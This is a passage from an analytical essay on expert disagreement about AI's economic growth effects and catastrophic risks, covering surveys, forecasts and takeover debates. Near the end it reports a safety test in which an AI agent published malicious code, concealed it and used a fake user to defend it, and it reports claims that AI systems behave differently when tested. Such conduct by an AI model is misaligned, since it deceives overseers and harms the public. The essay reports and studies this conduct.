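Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between 5.4% and 17.1%. Of US adults who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts a task to a quarter of its usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. A large saving could come from a better tool or from a workplace better suited to it, so it is hard to say whether this is a belief about AI's abilities or about its effects. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic's staff therefore know more than most people about what AI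 can do in a company that has reorganised around it, but such companies are still rare.

Anthropic has an interest in the result. It sells AI, polled its own employees and built the model. The conclusion that people expect less from AI because they have less experience with it also suits a company that wants them to use it more. But two of the survey's five authors are established academic economists, and one of them, Charles Jones, also co-wrote the paper on weak links that predicts modest growth for decades. The public's answers were also stable. A second survey of 7,613 adults in September implied growth of 5.6%.

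The studies conflict for a simpler reason than bias. They compare different people, and the overall forecast depends on multiplying two kinds of belief, how likely rapid AI progress is and how much growth would come with it. An economist with the median views in Karger and colleagues' survey gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects growth in the late 2040s to be 3.5% with it and about 2.3% without it. A hypothetical insider gives rapid progress an 80% chance and expects 20% growth with it. The table shows the overall forecast for each combination of their beliefs.

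| | Expects 3.5% growth if rapid | Expects 20% growth if rapid |
|---|---|---|
| **14% chance of rapid progress** | 2.5% (the economist) | 4.8% |
| **80% chance of rapid progress** | 3.3% | 16.5% (the insider) |

Adopting the insider's view of AI's abilities would raise the economist's forecast by less than one percentage point, while adopting the economist's view would lower the insider's forecast by nearly 12 points. Most of the 14-point gap exists only because the insider combines both beliefs, about abilities and about effects, so neither can be singled out as the main cause. Most economists are near the top left of the table, where beliefs about effects make more difference, which is what Karger and colleagues found.

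### What lies behind these beliefs

The two sides seldom disagree about the present. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 opinions expressed by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On jobs and on existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether a few people will receive most of the gains, whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and how much disruption is acceptable. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be why they hold their opinions.

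Some of the disagreement is about words. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu complains that people mistake goal-driven, autonomous behaviour for intelligence, though plants and insects have it too. He thinks AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. Someone with that view can accept every recent test result and still expect nothing like a country of geniuses. Even people who expect superintelligence soon may be forecasting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, including the development of a particular ability, its first impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

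A deeper difference is whether people reason from precedent or from mechanisms. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the institute's post thought the positions themselves might explain this difference, since anyone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them.

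Both groups use precedents, so the choice of precedent matters as much as the method. Electricity suggests a slow change of moderate size, while the arrival of humans suggests a fast and enormous one. Neither closely matches a machine that can outthink large organisations, because earlier technologies such as steam engines and computers never designed their successors, and early humans, unlike AI, could multiply without chip factories.

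Coey attributes most of the dispute to bottlenecks, which come up in nearly every study. METR's superforecasters cited physical barriers as a reason to doubt extreme events, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration pointed to tasks that would still need people. But how much a bottleneck matters depends on whether AI could learn to remove it. If robots can do the last essential jobs, the bottleneck disappears, so experts who seem to disagree about economics may in fact disagree about robotics.

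Professional training probably influences which of these considerations people notice. Growth economists have spent their careers explaining why growth has stayed near 2% a year through one invention after another, while AI researchers have watched computing trends continue for longer than almost anyone predicted. But training is far from decisive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, economists' growth forecasts for rapid AI progress were only one percentage point below those of the experts as a whole, which is small compared with the range of published forecasts. Economists also built most of the models in which growth explodes.

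Incentives may push forecasts in both directions. Staff at AI companies benefit if investors and customers expect a great deal from AI. One commenter on the institute's post argued that safety researchers have a motive too, because if the danger is real they are among the most important people in history. Economists may be ridiculed more for forecasting 20% growth than for forecasting 2% and proving too cautious. None of these studies measured how much such motives affect forecasts. In Karger and colleagues' survey, however, the AI experts thought rapid progress only slightly more likely than the economists did, even though about half the AI experts worked for AI companies. If self-interest strongly influenced forecasts, the difference should have been larger.

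### Three views in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, changed his forecast within about three months. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

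An important reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Critics say that AI is still poor at asking deep questions or founding new branches of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research needs these abilities less. Mathematicians want to understand, so a list of proved conjectures is worth little to them without new ideas. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better, and they can measure that, so persistence and combining known ideas could be enough. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out in 2017, and a researcher Patel knows believes people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

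METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic supported the same conclusion. Anthropic had also reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February.

One critic objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work in building AGI, since a model can raise its score on a bad measure without becoming more capable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests measures that would be hard to cheat, such as how quickly AI masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also accepts that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, but argues that AI good only at AI research could still produce more general AI, because methods such as the transformer turned out to work for much more than the task their inventors had in mind.

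That argument is incomplete, since AI did poorly in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method. Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but come late, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Still, Patel changed position after seeing what AI had done, which is the kind of evidence the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said would change their minds.

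Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Patel had expected a sharper disagreement. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion without extra chips that might bring ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo at over 50%.

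Erdil was the sceptic in this debate, but he does not expect AI's effects to be small. He co-wrote the paper that gives about even odds to widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. The two debaters disagree mostly about when the change will come and whether software alone can cause it. An economist who expects very capable AI to produce 3.5% growth disagrees with both of them.

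Their predictions for 2027 are also further apart than their probabilities suggest. Kokotajlo thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research that year. Erdil expected robots that could fold laundry at about human speed and AI that could beat any game on Steam, a large online games store.

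## Does a larger effect mean a greater danger?

How large AI's effects will be is a separate question from whether they will be good or bad. But some researchers argue that large effects are worrying in themselves, because a big enough change can destroy things people depend on even if nobody intends it.

### The argument from large impacts

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which Katja Grace and Nathan Young published in August 2024, includes an argument with two premises:

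1. AI will have very large effects relative to the scale of human society.
2. Large effects generally raise the chance of large risks.

Societies depend on conditions that people rarely think about, such as a stable climate, jobs that pay enough to live on, and governments that need their citizens' cooperation. A large change could end one of these as a side effect, so the argument doesn't depend on what AI will want or who will control it. *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) treats a stronger version as a separate argument. In that version, AGI would make people the second most intelligent species on Earth. The reasoning is that people control the world largely through their intelligence, so much more intelligent machines would end up in control unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

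Economists and AI researchers mostly argue about the first premise. The second is easier to check against history.

| Large change | What went well | What went badly |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Fed far more people and made cities possible | Early farmers were often shorter and sicker than foragers |
| Contact between Europe and the Americas | Maize and potatoes improved diets on other continents | The population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90%, largely through disease |
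| Industrialisation | Made rich countries more than ten times richer | Climate change and industrial warfare |
| Vaccines | Ended smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century | Nothing of comparable size |
| Nuclear fission | Low-carbon electricity | Weapons that could kill hundreds of millions |

Vaccines show that a change can be very large without being very dangerous, so the second premise is at best a tendency. It works better as the claim that only a large change could destroy a civilisation. Humanity survived every change in the table, but this is weak comfort, because nobody would be here to write about one it did not survive. Many societies in the Americas did not survive the changes they faced. Nuclear weapons have also come close to causing a disaster. In 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but another officer,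 Vasily Arkhipov, refused to agree.

In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher gave a reason to expect large changes to go wrong. If a microscope is nearly in focus, a tiny random turn of the knob has about an even chance of sharpening the picture, but a large random turn will almost certainly blur it. A society that works fairly well is similar. But people don't adopt technologies at random. They keep the ones that help, and regulate or abandon many of the others. The argument that larger changes are more dangerous is therefore strongest where people might lose the ability to make these choices.

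### From size to danger

More capable AI could give people more destructive power. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that AI will speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. Its example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1933 that nuclear chain reactions might be possible, five years before the discovery of fission. A surge of intelligent research might uncover several such technologies in quick succession.

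Research that helps attackers would also improve defences, and nobody knows which side would gain more. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could help attackers design biological weapons or find and destroy a rival's missile submarines. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions. The estimate includes cases where AI gains these capabilities but nobody uses them, so it is not a 20% chance of millions of deaths.

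Rapid change also leaves less time to correct mistakes. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed on a treaty to limit them thirteen years later, in 1987. If technical change ran ten times as fast, thirteen years' worth of new products and side effects would arrive in about sixteen months. AI might help scientists spot the damage sooner, but diplomats would still have to persuade their governments.

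Finally, advanced AI could shift power to whoever controls it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. A government or company whose machines did all of these people's work would need far less consent. Rendall and colleagues add that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it could end up in charge. They warn that a race between the United States and China would make this more likely, because each would be tempted to neglect safety.

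Growth forecasts are a poor guide to how dangerous AI will be, because not all of these dangers grow with AI's economic effect. A government could use AI to spy on all its citizens even if its economy grew by only 2% a year, and cures for most diseases could transform people's lives without giving anyone more power.

### Why a larger effect might be safer

Large gains could also make the world safer. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, give some of the reasons. Growth could ease tensions between countries and might largely remove scarcity as a cause of war. AI could help monitor arms control agreements and correct the misperceptions that lead governments into conflict. Countries with better medicine and more money also cope better with pandemics, earthquakes and failed harvests. An AI that helped a terrorist design a virus might be less dangerous if another AI could design the vaccine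 within days.

Slow progress also does harm, because people die of diseases that faster research might have cured. But if AI arrived five years later, most of its benefits would only be delayed, while a permanent catastrophe would eliminate them.

### The same panel on risks and benefits

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, about both sides of this argument in two consecutive surveys. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035. For the experts, that implies about a 31% chance by then. They most often expected it to come from errors in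 critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

That event could kill as few people as a plane crash. The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The next survey, in June and July, asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute reports it in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Both surveys used the panel's scenarios for AI progress by 2030.

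| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |

For this panel, faster progress makes very good and very bad outcomes both more likely. (In other studies, superforecasters have given far lower figures than experts for extreme events.)

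The forecasts also offer a rough test of the claim that AI will lower other risks. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance that a catastrophe of any kind will kill over 10% of people by 2100. AI accounts for 10 percentage points of that, leaving about 5 for war, natural pandemics and everything else. If progress is slow, AI accounts for 2 points, or about 30% of the total. That implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5 points for other causes. Subtracting medians is imprecise, but the panel doesn't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make the world much safer from other catastrophes.

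In the survey on risks, experts also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian. Two (China and Russia) now count as authoritarian on the index the panel used. Overall, the median expert expects little change by 2040, but gives about a 25% chance that four or more will be authoritarian if AI progresses rapidly. The median expert also gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

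Whether the gains outweigh the dangers depends heavily on what one counts. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of today's 8.3 billion people, the added risk would mean 66 million extra deaths on average, or about 2.7 billion lost years of life at 40 years per death. Giving 340 million Americans ten more years each would add slightly more, 3.4 billion years. But if the catastrophe killed everyone, the average loss would be 27 billion years, eight times the American gain, even without counting people who would never be born. If people everywhere gained ten years, the total gain would be about three times that loss.

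### Health and wealth without happiness

Experts expect economic growth in rich countries to reach 5% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, more than double the recent trend. They expect close to 6% in developing countries, about the rate of the 2000s. Some panellists worried that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and that poor countries would lose the industry that has usually made them richer.

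Yet the panel expects people to feel little better about their lives. In 2025 the world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, whether progress was slow or rapid, and none exceeded 6.1. Panellists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had barely moved the average. Some also expected a few people to receive most of the new wealth, or feared that people would lose their sense of purpose.

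The gains could still be valuable even if the score stays flat. Survey respondents rate their lives between the worst and the best possible for them, and their idea of the best may rise as medicine and technology improve. A child saved from malaria by a new drug gains a whole life but will barely change the average score, and may lower it if life is hard where they live. The forecasts also cover different periods, since most of the health gains come after 2040. Still, they are a reason not to treat growth in output as a measure of how much better off people will be.

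### What the scenarios can't show about cause

The panel's estimates of the risk by 2050 and by 2100 are both five times as high under rapid progress, but slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. As with the growth forecasts, futures with rapid progress may differ in other ways too, such as how careful people are. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk.

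Suppose some futures are careless, with weak rules and companies that race one another, and the rest are careful. AI kills over a tenth of humanity in 11% of careless futures and 1% of careful ones, however fast it progresses. Now suppose that 90% of futures with rapid progress are careless, compared with 10% of those with slow progress. The risks are:

Rapid: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

Slow: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

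These match the panel's figures for 2100, although speed causes none of the danger in this example, so slowing AI without making anyone more careful would save no one. The percentages alone don't show whether speed adds to the danger. The panel probably thinks it does, because both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

Forecasts of US cybercrime losses illustrate the problem. Experts expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress by 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. AI that doesn't exist until 2030 can't cause crime in 2026, so the forecasters must have taken rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI would already be more capable, or spreading faster, in 2026. The forecasts of benefits have the same problem.

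### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a takeover, as he defined it, AI systems would "call the shots" as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

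A week later, speaking as a private citizen in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave estimates for the next year. He put the risk of takeover nearer 10% than 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers don't slow down to take precautions. In that case, he thought there was perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within the year.

His main reason is that AI increasingly automates its own development. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was influenced by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and by METR's study of Anthropic.

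Christiano also thinks current training teaches AI to get high scores instead of helping people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the example he gives, a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task. When a person stood in its way, it hid what it had done and used a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable. The agent was trying to finish a task that people had set it, so the case is evidence of deception, not of a wish to rule. Christiano worries that a far more capable system could treat human control as a similar obstacle.

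Testing may not reveal the problem in time. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano warning that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. In a crisis, he said, AI could also recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether to blame the machines, the companies or the government.

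Even a company that noticed the danger might find it hard to slow down, because a rival could steal its methods and overtake it. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which he thinks could take six to 12 months, but he admits that few people agree.

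His estimate of the danger, about 50% within three years, is also higher than most. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, with no deadline. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, more than half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similar disempowerment.

### What sceptics answer

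The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues against scenarios of AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), has long held that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't bring a desire for power. Geoffrey Hinton starts from nearly the same idea, that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things". Pinker concludes that a superintelligence need not want to dominate anyone, while Hinton concludes that we can't count on it to want what is good for us. Both conclusions follow, so the dispute is about which goals training produces. AI systems have mostly behaved well so far, but they have never had the chance to take over.

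Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, also raises Pinker's question of where precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. The question is a fair criticism of Christiano's numbers, which are judgements and not the output of a tested model. It applies equally to anyone who confidently puts the risk at 0.1%.

Others doubt that AI could kill everyone soon, even if it tried. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that people who predict extinction treat the physical world like a game of chess, which the cleverer player always wins. Kaveh says that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated attack on the whole world without being detected. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, sees no realistic way for AI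 to kill everyone in at least the next three years. Decker also thinks that if the leading companies paused, less careful ones would catch up.

These are good objections to scenarios of extinction by 2030, such as one ending of *AI 2027*, but they are weaker against a takeover as Christiano defines it. A takeover needn't kill everyone, and an AI that controlled governments or armies could have people do the physical work.

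Ege Erdil instead doubts the timing. In the debate hosted by Patel, he said his doubts about a software-only singularity were also his main difference with Christiano. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would become more competent than any human expert before 2029.

The risk of an AI takeover can be substantial even if such AI will probably not be built soon. Erdil gives a 20% chance that it will be built before 2029. If people would lose control of it in 60% of cases, which is roughly in line with Christiano's forecasts, the chance of a takeover by AI built before 2029 would be 12%. Someone who accepts Erdil's estimate would have to believe that people would keep control more than 95% of the time to put this risk below 1%.
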